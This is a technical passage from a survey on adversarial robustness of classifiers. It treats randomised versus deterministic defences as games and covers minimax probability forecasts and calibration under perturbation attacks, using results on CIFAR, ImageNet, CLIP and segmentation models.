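Pinot and colleagues consider two labels, +1 and −1, and classifiers that output the sign of a continuous function. If the attacker isn't penalised for perturbing inputs, a trivial equilibrium can arise. For example, the inputs of each label might follow a bell curve on a line, with the best boundary halfway between the two. The attacker pushes every input as far as possible towards the boundary. The curves move closer together, but the halfway point stays where it was, so the defender can't improve. The attacker also moves inputs that the classifier already gets wrong and inputs too far away to cross, since moving them isn't penalised.

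To rule out this behaviour, Pinot and colleagues subtract a penalty λΩ from the attacker's payoff, where λ is between 0 and 1 and Ω is either the share of inputs that the attacker moves or the average distance of the moves. With this penalty, the attacker will move an input only if doing so turns a right answer into a wrong one.

No classifier that uses both labels can then be in a pure equilibrium, provided that both labels occur everywhere with some probability. Take a boundary at 0, with label +1 to its right, and let ε = 0.5. The attacker's best response moves every input of label +1 out of the strip between 0 and 0.5. It leaves the strip's original inputs of label −1 in place, because the classifier already misclassifies them. After the attack, the strip contains only inputs of label −1, so the defender's best response is to label it −1. The classifier labels it +1, so it is not a best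 response to the attack.

Pinot and colleagues infer that adversarial training can never produce a perfect defence, because each round of training makes a different attack optimal. The defender and the attacker cycle, as they did in the two-by-two table without a saddle point.

They also prove that randomising between two classifiers can improve on any single classifier h₁. Let h₂ be the defender's best response to the best penalised attack on h₁, and let the defender use h₁ with probability α and h₂ otherwise. When the attacker is penalised for the share of inputs it moves, this randomised defence has a strictly lower penalised loss than h₁ for every α between max(λ, 1−λ) and 1.

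The lower limit on α explains the gain. Fooling h₂ alone raises the expected error by 1−α, which is less than the penalty λ for moving an input, so the attacker has no reason to do it. The defender therefore benefits where h₂ corrects h₁, without the attacker exploiting h₂'s own weaknesses. With λ = 0.1, however, h₂ can have a weight of at most 0.1, so randomising can't improve on h₁ by more than 0.1. The guaranteed gain shrinks towards zero as λ does, and the result offers no advantage against an attacker who faces no penalty for moving inputs.

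### Why a mixed equilibrium exists

Meunier and colleagues drop the penalty and allow both players to randomise. They prove that

inf_μ max_(Q ∈ A_ε(D)) J(μ, Q) = max_(Q ∈ A_ε(D)) inf_μ J(μ, Q).

The theorem has three main assumptions. Closed balls in the input space must be compact, which is true of ordinary finite-dimensional spaces. The loss must lie between 0 and some fixed limit. For each classifier, the loss must be upper semicontinuous in the input, which means that wherever it jumps, it takes the higher value at that point. If the loss counts label errors, an input exactly on the decision boundary must therefore count as a mistake.

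The proof uses the fact that the attacker's set A_ε(D) is compact and convex. No attack moves any input by more than ε, so the perturbed data can't escape to infinity, and the limit of a sequence of permitted attacks is also permitted. This makes the set compact. It is convex because a mixture of two permitted attacks is permitted, and the defender's set of lotteries is convex too. The payoff is linear in μ and in Q, and the assumption about jumps prevents it from dropping in the limit. A minimax theorem by Ky Fan then implies that the two values are equal. The theorem requires only one player's set to be compact, so the set of classifiers can be arbitrarily large and irregular.

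The attacker always has an optimal strategy, but the defender may only be able to approach one. For any δ > 0, some lottery comes within δ of the value of the game. An exact equilibrium exists if Θ is finite, or if Θ is compact and the loss, as a function of the classifier, takes the lower value wherever it jumps.

Several payoffs for uncertainty estimates meet these assumptions. The full Brier score never exceeds 2, and it varies continuously with the input if the network's activation functions are continuous. The logarithmic loss has no upper limit in general, but it is at most about 10 bits if the defender never reports a probability below 0.001. A loss for prediction sets with a fixed threshold also meets the assumptions if ties at the threshold count against the defender. Calibration error does not meet them because it is not an average of separate losses.

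The theorem shows that the best lottery attains the value of the game, at least approximately, but not that it is better than the best single classifier.

### A defender who also moves the input

*A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Pal and Vidal, 2020) studies a variant in which the classifier stays fixed and the defender also perturbs the input. The attacker adds a vector a(x) and the defender adds a vector v, each of length at most ε, and they choose at the same time. The attacker's vector can depend on the original input x, but the defender's cannot, because the defender sees only the perturbed input. The attacker scores 1 if the label changes and −1 if it doesn't.

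Their equilibrium requires the decision boundary to be flat near the data. The players can together move an input by 2ε, and the classifier has to behave like a linear function within that distance. This condition fails for inputs close to a corner, where two flat pieces of the boundary meet.

If the boundary is flat, the attacker should move the input straight towards it, whatever the defender does. This is the fast gradient method (FGM), the L₂ version of FGSM. An input keeps its label if its distance from the boundary, plus the component of v pointing away from the boundary, is at least ε. The defender must find the v that protects the largest share of inputs.

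Suppose ε = 1 and the boundary is a vertical line, with the inputs labelled +1 lying 0.6 to its right and those labelled −1 lying 1.5 to its left. Without a defence, the attacker can flip every input labelled +1. If the defender shifts every input to the right by 0.45, both groups end up 1.05 from the boundary and the attacker can flip none. If the inputs labelled −1 were also only 0.6 away, any shift could protect at most one group.

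Pal and Vidal call the equilibrium defence randomised smoothing, because the defender draws v at random from all the best shifts. The name usually refers to adding Gaussian noise with the same variance in every direction, whereas these shifts depend on the classifier. A single best v is also optimal, because the attacker's best move doesn't depend on v and the defender therefore gains nothing by concealing it.

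In tests on pairs of MNIST digits, FGM cut approximate accuracy from 99.9% to 53.3%, and the defence raised it to 71.2%. PGD, usually the stronger attack, reduced accuracy less, to 71.9% without the defence and 94.0% with it. This agrees with the flat-boundary model, in which no attack can do more damage than FGM.

### Two classifiers with different weak spots

Hiding the draw helps the defender when the attacker needs different attacks for different classifiers. Suppose the labels are 0 and 1, and an input's true label is 1. Within the ε-ball around the input, classifier 1 is wrong only in region A and classifier 2 only in region B, and the two regions don't overlap. The attacker can move the input into either region, but not both. The table shows the defender's loss.

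| | Attacker moves to A | Attacker moves to B |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Classifier 2 | 0 | 1 |

Either classifier alone loses 1, because the attacker moves to the region where that classifier is wrong. An even mix loses 1/2 in both regions, and any other mix loses more in one of them. The attacker's equilibrium strategy is also an even mix. The game is the same as matching pennies, in which one player wins if two hidden coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ.

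An attacker who sees the draw can choose A against classifier 1 and B against classifier 2, which restores the loss to 1. An attacker who can't see it can submit the same perturbation repeatedly. If the defender draws afresh each time, five attempts produce at least one wrong answer with probability 1 − (1/2)⁵, or about 97%. The guarantee of 1/2 therefore suits a defender who cares about the long-run error rate more than one for whom a single error is a disaster.

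If the defender can also choose a third classifier, which outputs label 1 whenever at least one of the other two does, the value of the game falls from 1/2 to 0. Classifier 2 is right in region A and classifier 1 is right in region B, so classifier 3 is right in both and adds a row of zeros to the table. The even mix was the defender's best strategy only because no such classifier was available.

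The example Meunier and colleagues use to motivate randomisation has the same feature. Inputs labelled −1 are at 0 on a line, and inputs labelled +1 are split equally between −1 and 1. Both labels are equally common, and the attacker can move each input by 1. Two simple classifiers each have a loss of 1 under attack, and an even mix of them has a loss of 3/4, but a classifier that always outputs −1 has a loss of only 1/2.

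### Replacing the lottery with a vote

Classifier 3 has a weakness of its own. On inputs whose true label is 0, it is wrong wherever either of the original classifiers is wrong. Suppose there is a second input, with true label 0, around which classifiers 1 and 2 are again wrong in separate regions. Let classifier 4 output label 1 only when both of them do. If 70% of the data are copies of the first input and 30% are copies of the second, the worst-case losses are:

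| | True label 1 | True label 0 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 or 2 alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Even mix of 1 and 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| Classifier 3 (either) | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Classifier 4 (both) | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |

The loss of the mix is the average of the losses of classifiers 3 and 4, so one of these two is at least as good as the mix. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that this always happens with two labels. Let h(x) be the probability that the lottery outputs label 1 for input x. For any threshold t between 0 and 1, let h_t be the deterministic classifier that outputs label 1 when h(x) > t.

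Consider an input with true label 0. The attacker looks for the point in the ball where h is highest, and if h reaches 0.7 there, the lottery loses 0.7. At that point h_t is wrong for every t below 0.7, which is 70% of all thresholds. For an input with true label 1, the same argument applies to the point where h is lowest. Averaged over all thresholds, the deterministic classifiers therefore lose as much as the lottery:

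R(h) = ∫₀¹ R(h_t) dt ≥ inf_t R(h_t).

The equality holds if the lottery is over finitely many classifiers or if h is continuous. Otherwise, the lottery's loss is at least the integral, so the conclusion still holds.

For a lottery over a finite list, h_t is a weighted vote among its members. For a classifier that adds random noise to its input, h_t is the deterministic form of randomised smoothing, which outputs the label that comes up often enough under the noise. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) removes the randomness from noisy classifiers in another way, by drawing a set of noise values once and building a deterministic classifier from them. If there are enough draws, this classifier's loss under attack is, with high probability, closely related to that of the randomised original. One reason to remove the randomness is that, in critical decisions, the same input should always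 get the same label.

Pinot and colleagues' result doesn't contradict this theorem, because their game penalises the attacker for every perturbation. When the defender randomises, each perturbation is less likely to succeed and so less worth the penalty.

### When a lottery beats every available classifier

A vote helps only if it is among the classifiers the defender is allowed to use. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give an example with four points in the plane, where the defender may use only linear classifiers. The best linear classifier has a loss of 1/3, and an even mix of two of them has a loss of 1/4. A vote between two linear classifiers has a bent boundary, so the defender can't use it. If the vote were allowed, its loss would be at most 1/4 by the theorem. Any deterministic classifier's loss on these data is a multiple of 1/6, so the vote's loss would in fact be at most 1/6.

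Classifier 3 outputs label 1 on the union of the regions where classifiers 1 and 2 do, and classifier 4 on their intersection. If the defender's set contains every classifier built from its members by unions and intersections, a lottery over finitely many of them brings no advantage. This explains why some papers find optimal deterministic classifiers while others recommend randomising. Papers that find deterministic optima usually allow practically any function as a classifier, so the defender's set contains all the votes. A neural network of fixed size may be unable to reproduce a vote among several networks of that size. A vote also takes more computation than a lottery, because it runs every network on each input instead of just one.

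For a limited set of classifiers, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give an exact formula for the benefit of a lottery:

R(μ) = E_(θ∼μ)[R(θ)] − E_((x,y)∼D)[π(x, y)].

The matching penny gap, π, is the probability of drawing a classifier that the attacker could fool on (x, y) with some perturbation, minus the highest probability that any single perturbation fools the drawn classifier. In the two-region example, the gap is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. Since the first term on the right is the loss against an attacker who sees the draw, the average gap is how much the defender reduces the loss by hiding the draw.

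A lottery beats the best single classifier exactly when the average gap is larger than the members' average loss minus the best classifier's loss. If the best classifier has a loss of 0.40 and another has a loss of 0.50, their average loss in an even mix is 0.45, so the average gap must be more than 0.05. Adding a much weaker classifier is therefore rarely worthwhile unless its weak spots are very different from those of the others.

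The gap is zero if the classifiers' decision regions are nested like the rings of a target, because a perturbation that fools the more robust classifier also fools the less robust one. At the other extreme, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues construct an infinite family of linear classifiers in which each classifier is fooled by exactly one perturbation, and no two by the same one. Any one of these classifiers used alone has a loss of 1, but choosing among them uniformly at random brings the loss down to 0.

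With three or more labels, a lottery can beat every deterministic classifier, even if the defender may choose any function. Suppose three inputs with labels 1, 2 and 3 lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle, and ε is half the length of a side. The attacker can then move each input to the midpoint of either adjacent side, so two inputs can reach each midpoint. A deterministic classifier gives each midpoint one label. To protect the input with label 1, it must assign that label to both neighbouring midpoints, which lets the attacker make it mislabel the other two inputs. The same holds for the other labels, so its average loss is at least 2/3. A lottery that chooses between the two nearby labels at each midpoint with equal probability has an average loss of only 1/2.

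Such a triangle cannot arise with two labels, because each conflict involves one input of each label. In *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) use graph theory to study the multiclass case for discrete data and conclude that randomisation can be crucial to robustness there.

### Stronger attacks on randomised ensembles

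Early experiments seemed to show that choosing at random between neural networks was much more robust than using a single network. Pinot and colleagues trained one network adversarially and a second on perturbed inputs that fooled the first, then used the first with probability 0.8 and the second otherwise. Under PGD attack, the mixture's accuracy was 55% on CIFAR-10 and 40% on CIFAR-100, compared with 42% and 26% for adversarial training alone. Its accuracy on clean images was slightly lower, at 80% instead of 83% on CIFAR-10.

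Their version of PGD raised the average loss of the two networks. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, found that this is the wrong objective for an attacker who wants label errors. Suppose that both classifiers give the true label a probability of 0.51 between regions A and B, while in region A one gives it 0.40 and the other 0.95. The average logarithmic loss is 0.97 bits between the regions and only 0.70 bits in region A. An attack that raises the average loss will therefore move the input to a point between the regions, where both classifiers are still right. When Dbouk and Shanbhag gave PGD a random starting point and ten restarts to strengthen the attack, measured accuracy instead rose from 61.1% to 63.0%.

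The ARC attack considers the networks in a randomised ensemble one at a time, starting with the one most likely to be chosen. For each network, it estimates the nearest decision boundary, adds a step towards it and keeps the step only if the ensemble's expected accuracy doesn't rise. For linear classifiers with two labels, ARC provably finds a harmful perturbation of an input that all the members classify correctly, whenever one exists.

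Dbouk and Shanbhag used ARC to attack lotteries trained with Pinot and colleagues' method. The table gives accuracy under attack, with ε = 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for the other datasets. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

| Dataset | Single network, PGD | Lottery, PGD on average loss | Lottery, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 53.6% | 66.0% | 52.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
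| CIFAR-100 | 22.3% | 33.4% | 17.5% |
| ImageNet | 24.3% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

In all four cases, the apparent gain turned into a loss. When Dbouk and Shanbhag varied the probabilities and measured the result with ARC, the best result came from always using the adversarially trained network.

They also tested three networks trained with another method to have different weaknesses. Each network kept about 87% accuracy on perturbations designed for the others, which suggests a large matching penny gap. If no perturbation could fool two of them at once, an even lottery should have kept roughly two thirds of its accuracy. Under ARC it kept 14.9%. Perturbations designed for one network may therefore leave the others unharmed even when a different perturbation can fool more than one of them.

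Meunier and colleagues trained their networks against the current lottery, adjusting its probabilities during training. They reported an improvement of just over 1% on CIFAR-10 compared with ordinary adversarial training, but training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four. They tested with a gradient-based attack adapted to lotteries, and the improvement might be smaller or disappear under ARC. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, derived upper and lower bounds on the loss of randomised ensembles.

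These results count against the lotteries trained so far, not against the theory. The gain from a lottery depends on the matching penny gap, and in these ensembles the gap was too small to make up for the weaker members.

### Probability forecasts don't need a lottery

A classifier that must output a single label can hedge only by randomising, but one that reports probabilities can hedge by dividing them among the labels. At the midpoint between the inputs with labels 1 and 2, a randomised classifier might report (1, 0, 0) or (0, 1, 0) with equal probability. If the true label is 1, its full Brier score is 0 half of the time and 2 the other half, an average of 1. The deterministic forecast (1/2, 1/2, 0) scores only 1/2.

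The same holds for any lottery over forecasters when the loss is convex in the forecast, as the Brier score and the logarithmic loss are. Convexity means that the loss of an average forecast is at most the average of the losses. This is true at every point in the ball, including the one that is worst for the average forecast. If p_θ(x) is the forecast of model θ and p̄(x) is the average of these forecasts over μ, then

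R(p̄) ≤ R(μ).

A defender who can report the average of several networks, as a deep ensemble does, therefore never needs to pick one at random. Averaging also leaves no random draw for an attacker to observe. The drawback, as with a vote, is that every network has to process every input.

Meunier and colleagues also prove that if the set of classifiers is convex and the loss is convex in the classifier, the inf-sup and sup-inf values are equal even when the defender uses only pure strategies. They consider this result of limited use for label errors, because no convex loss is a good substitute for the error rate under attack. For forecasts, the payoff is the Brier score itself, so no substitute is needed. The result applies directly to the set of all continuous forecasts, which is convex because the average of two continuous forecasts is continuous. It doesn't apply to the weights of a single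 neural network, because the loss is not convex in the weights.

Prediction sets fall between labels and forecasts. At the midpoint, the defender can cover both possible labels without randomising by reporting the set {1, 2}, but this set contains an extra label. No set lies halfway between {1} and {1, 2}, so the averaging argument doesn't apply, and a defender who reports sets may still gain by randomising.

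## How confident the defender's forecast should be

A defender who reports probabilities doesn't need to choose randomly among forecasts, so the best strategy is a single forecast for each input. That forecast should match the true label probabilities in the attacked data, which can differ from those in the clean data. The defender has some freedom in what to forecast on inputs that the strongest attack never produces, and its choices there determine how good the forecasts are when nobody attacks.

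### The least favourable distribution

Let the payoff be a proper loss ℓ(p, y), such as the logarithmic loss or the full Brier score. Suppose first that the attacker commits to a distribution Q of perturbed examples, chosen from the set A_ε(D) of distributions within reach. The defender then faces an ordinary forecasting problem. At a perturbed input x′ the labels occur with probabilities Q(y | x′), and because the loss is proper, the defender can do no better than to report exactly these. The resulting average loss is

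E_(x′∼Q) [ H_ℓ(Q(· | x′)) ], where H_ℓ(q) = min_p Σ_k q_k ℓ(p, k).

H_ℓ is the ordinary entropy for the logarithmic loss and 1 − Σ_k q_k² for the Brier score. An attacker who moves first picks the distribution Q* that maximizes the average of H_ℓ over inputs. Statisticians call Q* the least favourable distribution. The attacker can't change how often each label occurs, so under the logarithmic loss Q* is the distribution whose inputs carry the least information about their labels.

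Now let the defender move first, and suppose that the order of play makes no difference, so that both orders lead to the same value V. A minimax forecast p* loses at most V against any attack, including Q*. But no forecast loses less than V against Q*, so p* must be a best response to it. With the logarithmic loss or the Brier score, only the true probabilities attain the minimum, which gives

p*(x′) = Q*(· | x′)

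at every input x′ that occurs under Q*, apart from a set of probability zero. Elsewhere the equation says nothing. There p* only has to ensure that the attacker gains nothing by moving inputs to those places.

### Two inputs that can meet

Suppose a point has label 0 with probability 0.8 and label 1 with probability 0.2. Points with label 0 start at −1 on a line, and points with label 1 start at +1. Let f(x) be the forecast probability of label 1 at x. The attacker can move a point by at most ε = 1, so a point with label 0 can end up anywhere from −2 to 0, and a point with label 1 anywhere from 0 to 2. Points with different labels can therefore meet only at 0.

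The attacker's best strategy is to move everything there. An input at 0 then carries no information, the defender forecasts 0.2, and the average loss is

−0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ 0.50 nats.

(A nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms and equals 1.44 bits.) No attack can achieve more, because a defender who forecasts 0.2 everywhere loses this amount whatever the attacker does.

That constant forecast is minimax, but so is one that gives label 1 a probability of 0 to the left of the origin, 0.2 at the origin and 1 to the right. The attacker does the most damage to it by moving both labels to the origin, and the loss is again 0.50. Any forecast is minimax if it equals 0.2 at the origin, is at most 0.2 wherever the attacker can move label 0, and is at least 0.2 wherever the attacker can move label 1. The table compares three such forecasts. The sloping one rises linearly from 0 at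 −1 to 0.2 at the origin, then linearly to 1 at +1.

| Forecast | Clean loss | Worst loss, ε = 1 | Worst loss, ε = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Step | 0 | 0.50 | Infinite |
| Sloping | 0 | 0.50 | 0.61 |

These three forecasts do equally well in the worst case for ε = 1, although two of them are perfect on clean data and the constant one is useless. As long as the attacker stays within this limit, the constant forecast does no better than the other two for any perturbation, so there is no reason to choose it. But if the defender has underestimated ε, the attacker can push a point with label 0 slightly past the origin, where the step forecast gives label 1 a probability of 1. The sloping forecast is just as good on clean data and loses much less from this mistake.

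### Maximum entropy as minimax play

Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, analyse a simpler game with no inputs. Nature replaces the attacker and chooses a distribution P of the outcome from a known set Γ. A decision maker announces a forecast q and loses −ln q(y) when the outcome is y. If Nature moves first, the decision maker's best forecast is P itself and the expected loss is the entropy of P, so Nature chooses the distribution in Γ with the highest entropy.

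Under the maximum entropy principle, a forecaster chooses that same distribution, but the principle's justification has long been controversial. Grünwald and Dawid justify it with game theory. If Γ is closed (it contains the limits of its sequences) and convex (it contains all mixtures of its members), then under very general conditions the distribution with the highest entropy is also the forecaster's only minimax forecast. Without convexity, this can fail. Suppose Γ contains only "always label 1" and "always label 2". Both have zero entropy, yet a forecaster who doesn't know which one applies can't guarantee a loss below ln 2, or about 0.69. If Γ also contains their mixtures, Nature can choose the even one, whose entropy is ln 2, so the highest entropy equals the lowest loss the forecaster can guarantee.

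The proof is easiest when the forecaster knows only an average. Suppose a machine can have zero, one or two faults, and the average number is known to be 0.5. The distribution with the highest entropy has the form p_k = c·rᵏ, which here is (0.616, 0.268, 0.116). The logarithm of p_k changes by the same amount with each extra fault, so the expected loss from forecasting it depends only on the average number of faults. The loss is 0.90 nats whether the true distribution is (0.5, 0.5, 0) or (0.75, 0, 0.25). Nature therefore can't push the loss above 0.90, and it can stop the forecaster from getting below 0.90 by choosing the maximum-entropy distribution itself.

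Grünwald and Dawid extend the result to other losses by replacing the entropy with H_ℓ and adding further regularity conditions. The contest over perturbed inputs fits this scheme if the outcome is the pair (x′, y), the decision is the whole forecast function, and Γ is A_ε(D). The attacker then maximises the average entropy of the label given the perturbed input.

Equal loss across the opponent's options also identifies the equilibrium when the attacker can choose where to move an input. Suppose label 0 is at 0 with probability 0.4, while label 1 is at −2 with probability 0.1 and at +2 with probability 0.5, and ε = 1. Label 0 can overlap with label 1 at either −1 or +1. If the attacker always moves label 0 to +1, the label 1 inputs from −2 overlap with no label 0 inputs, and the defender can limit the loss to 0.62 nats. The attacker does better by moving label 0 to −1 one time in six and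 to +1 otherwise. Label 1 then makes up 60% of the inputs at both points, the defender forecasts 0.6 at both, and the loss rises to 0.67 nats. Against that forecast, label 0 produces the same loss at either point, so the attacker can't gain by changing the split.

Grünwald and Dawid don't advocate minimax play. They warn that it has problems, as all minimax approaches do, and that maximum entropy can conflict with Bayesian updating. For a classifier, the most obvious drawback is that the defender prepares for an attack that may never happen.

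### The attacker as a mover of probability mass

The derivation above assumed that the order of play makes no difference. The theorem of Meunier and colleagues guarantees this only for losses with an upper limit, and the logarithmic loss has none. Frank and Niles-Weed (2022) remove this requirement for problems with two labels in *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification*.

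The attacker is described using optimal transport, the theory of moving mass from one distribution to another. The ∞-Wasserstein distance between two distributions is, roughly, the smallest d for which one can be rearranged into the other without moving any piece farther than d. The set A_ε(D) contains every distribution within distance ε of the clean distribution D, with the distance measured separately for each label.

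The theorem covers losses of the form φ(f) when the label is 1 and φ(−f) when it is 0. The function φ must be nonnegative and nonincreasing, approach zero as f grows, and take the lower value wherever it jumps. Both the logarithmic loss and the Brier score have this form if f is the logarithm of the forecast odds, ln(p/(1−p)). The defender may choose practically any function of the input as f, including one that takes infinite values, which correspond to forecasts of 0 or 1.

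Under these conditions the game has the same value whichever player moves first, and both players have optimal strategies. A forecast and an attack are both optimal exactly when the attack is a best response to the forecast and the forecast minimises the expected loss at each input under the attack. Any optimal attack meets these conditions with any optimal forecast. In the two-point example, moving everything to the origin is the attacker's best response to each of the three forecasts in the table.

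Frank and Niles-Weed also prove that a single forecast function is optimal for every loss of this kind, so a defender who doesn't know whether the logarithmic loss or the Brier score will apply can use the same forecast for both. The strongest attack need not depend on the loss either. Frank and Niles-Weed suggest that this helps explain why perturbations designed for one network often work on another, since the worst attack depends on the data and not on a particular model.

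Whether the attacker needs to randomize depends on the data. In the three-input example, the attacker had to send a single input to different places at random. If the inputs are spread out smoothly and the attacker's limit is an L₂ distance, the worst attack can send each input to one place. Whether this also holds for the L∞ distance, which is common in work on images, is an open question.

The follow-up, *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (2023), derives the same equality for plain label errors from the theorem for one of these losses. However, Frank and Niles-Weed cite a result that when a defender trains on any of a family of losses used in practice, the model can approach the smallest possible loss under attack without approaching the smallest possible error rate.

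Calculating the worst attack is harder than proving that it exists. According to Frank and Niles-Weed, García Trillos and co-authors rewrite the problem as transport between several distributions at once so that they can use existing algorithms. In *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries*, Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2021) compute the lowest logarithmic loss that any classifier could have under attack on several practical datasets, and the forecasts that attain it. They found that existing robust training methods have a higher loss than this minimum at larger perturbation sizes, so part of that loss comes from the training method and the best possible forecasts would avoid it.

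### Three meanings of calibration under attack

By the equation for p*, a minimax forecast is calibrated against the equilibrium attacker. This property is much weaker than it sounds, because it doesn't guarantee calibration on clean data or against every permitted attack, as the two-point example shows. The "timid" forecast in this table is minimax like the others, and it gives label 1 a probability of 0.1 to the left of the origin, 0.2 at the origin and 0.6 to the right.

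| Forecast | Calibrated against the equilibrium attacker | Calibrated on clean data | Calibrated against every attacker | Clean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.50 |
| Step | Yes | Yes | No | 0 |
| Timid | Yes | No | No | 0.19 |

On clean data the timid forecast is always underconfident, and its calibration error is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.16. The step forecast is perfectly calibrated on clean data, but an attacker can make it miscalibrated by moving only inputs with label 1 to the origin. Every input there then has label 1 while the forecast is still 0.2, which gives a calibration error of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The average loss under this attack is 0.32 nats, well below the value of the game, so a guarantee on the loss doesn't carry over to the calibration error.

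Only the constant forecast stays calibrated under every attack in this example. If the attacker moves only label 1 to the origin, a forecast of 0.2 there is calibrated only if the inputs at −1 also get 0.2. If the attacker moves only label 0, the inputs at +1 must also get 0.2. A forecast of 0 or 1 at the origin is miscalibrated if the attacker moves the opposite label there. Calibration against every attacker is therefore a poor goal by itself, since it can force the defender to ignore the input.

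### Training against attacks on confidence

Attackers can substantially change the calibration of real networks. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* tests variants of the ACE attack that raise or lower a network's confidence without changing its predicted label. On ImageNet, with ε = 2/255, lowering the probability of the true label raised the calibration error of an ordinary network from 3.70% to 47.23%. An adversarially trained network's error started at 9.03%, and the most damaging variant raised it only to 13.54%. Another variant raised that network's confidence in whatever it predicted and reduced the error to 0.91%, evidently because the network had been underconfident.

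One response is to train the attacker as well. *Segment Anything with Robust Uncertainty-Accuracy Correlation* (Zhou, Toussaint and colleagues, 2026) does this for segmentation, the task of marking which pixels belong to an object. SAM2, a general-purpose segmentation model, gives each marked region a single confidence score. The paper replaces the model's last stage with one that reports an uncertainty for every pixel. Two other networks act as the attacker. One changes the colours of objects and the other bends their outlines, both within set limits. A layer that reverses the sign of the gradient lets a single training pass improve both the segmentation model and the attacker.

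The attacker maximises the segmentation loss plus a calibration loss, which for a pixel with error e and uncertainty u is proportional to

e·exp(−u) + (1 − e)·exp(u).

The calibration loss is large when the model is certain and wrong or uncertain and right. The defender trains on the segmentation loss but not on the calibration loss, so the contest isn't exactly zero-sum. There is a good reason to leave the calibration loss out of training, which is that it isn't a proper loss. Uncertainty u runs from 0 to 1, and if a pixel's chance of error is below one half, the calibration loss is smallest on average at u = 0. A defender trained on it would learn to report no uncertainty about a pixel that the model gets wrong 40% of the time.

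Zhou and colleagues trained a model against a learned attacker on one collection of video frames, tested it on 23 others, and compared it with an otherwise identical model trained without the attacker. With the attacker, calibration error fell slightly, from 0.123 to 0.117. A second measure, of how often the model is either right and certain or wrong and uncertain, rose from 55.4% to 63.7%, where random uncertainty would score about 50%. Training on PGD attacks instead gave 0.130 and 52.9%, both worse than training without an attacker. On data like the training collection, the learned attacker lowered the second measure from 86.9% to 81.6%. The 23 other collections contained unfamiliar kinds of images, not deliberate attacks, so the results are evidence that a learned attacker is useful for training, but only indirect evidence about the game.

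*Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (Lu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) deals with attacks directly. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with short texts such as "This is a photo of a dog", which lets it use categories it was never trained to recognise. On most of 16 datasets, label-changing attacks with ε = 1/255 lowered both CLIP's accuracy and the entropy of its forecasts, which means it became more confident, although none of these attacks aimed at its confidence.

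Their remedy draws on an existing approach called evidential deep learning and converts the similarity between the image and each text into a positive amount of evidence. Fine-tuning then minimises the logarithmic loss on attacked images plus a penalty for any difference between the evidence on the attacked image and on the clean one. The penalty takes account of the total evidence as well as its division among the labels. These are averages over the 16 datasets:

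| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 64.5% | 0.5% |
| Logarithmic loss on attacked images only | 43.8% | 28.7% |
| With a penalty on probabilities | 45.1% | 28.8% |
| With the penalty on evidence | 54.2% | 30.6% |

Under AutoAttack with ε = 2/255, Lu and colleagues report a lower calibration error than existing methods and the highest accuracy. But the equilibrium forecast doesn't in general equal the clean one. Where the attacker can move inputs with different labels to the same point, as at the origin of the two-point example, the penalty pulls the forecast towards two different clean forecasts. The penalty is sensible when the clean forecasts are good and the attacker can move only a few inputs to the same point. A failure of these conditions may explain why the method did poorly on satellite images, where its accuracy under AutoAttack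 was only 2.3%. Lu and colleagues attribute the poor result to CLIP's weakness on images so unlike its training data.

### Certified bounds on calibration

Measured attacks give only a lower bound on the harm, while a certificate gives a limit that no permitted attack can exceed. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* starts from networks that average their output over Gaussian noise. For each input, existing theory gives a radius within which the predicted label can't change, along with upper and lower limits on the confidence. The exact worst-case top-label Brier score follows directly from these, but the worst-case calibration error is harder to find because the attacker can also change which bin each confidence falls into.

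The researchers write this choice as an optimisation problem with yes-or-no variables for the bins and continuous ones for the confidences. Their solver finishes within minutes and finds errors up to 0.2 higher than gradient ascent does. It may not reach the true maximum, so the result is only an estimate of the worst case.

They also use such attacks for training. Starting from adversarially trained networks, they fine-tune on perturbations that raise either the Brier score or the estimated worst-case calibration error, while the defender minimises the logarithmic loss. On CIFAR-10, the best estimated worst-case calibration errors among networks of nearly equal certified accuracy were:

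| L₂ radius | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy | 83–86% | 74–78% | 56–59% | 35–38% |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 10.9% | 27.8% | 49.3% | 56.4% |
| Fine-tuned on Brier attacks | 10.0% | 27.1% | 41.3% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuned on calibration attacks | 10.1% | 27.2% | 42.2% | 47.1% |

The gains are small at small radii and larger where the problem is worst. But a calibration error of 47% is still possible, which is too large for anyone to rely on the reported confidence. On ImageNet, the improvement was only 1–2%.

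*CalCErt* (Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound on calibration error under attack that needs no special training. For each bin of confidences, the bound is the sum of the calibration error on clean data, an allowance for the limited number of examples, and the radius R times the steepest rate at which the confidence changes with the input. On eight sets of medical images with R = 0.1, the measured error under attack stayed below the bound in 90% to 99% of bins for the two smaller of three vision transformers. When the error measured on perturbed calibration data was used as the bound instead, this held in only 34% to 48% of bins. The CalCErt bounds were loose, however, and differed from the measured error by 0.32 to 0.50 on average, on a scale with a maximum of 1.

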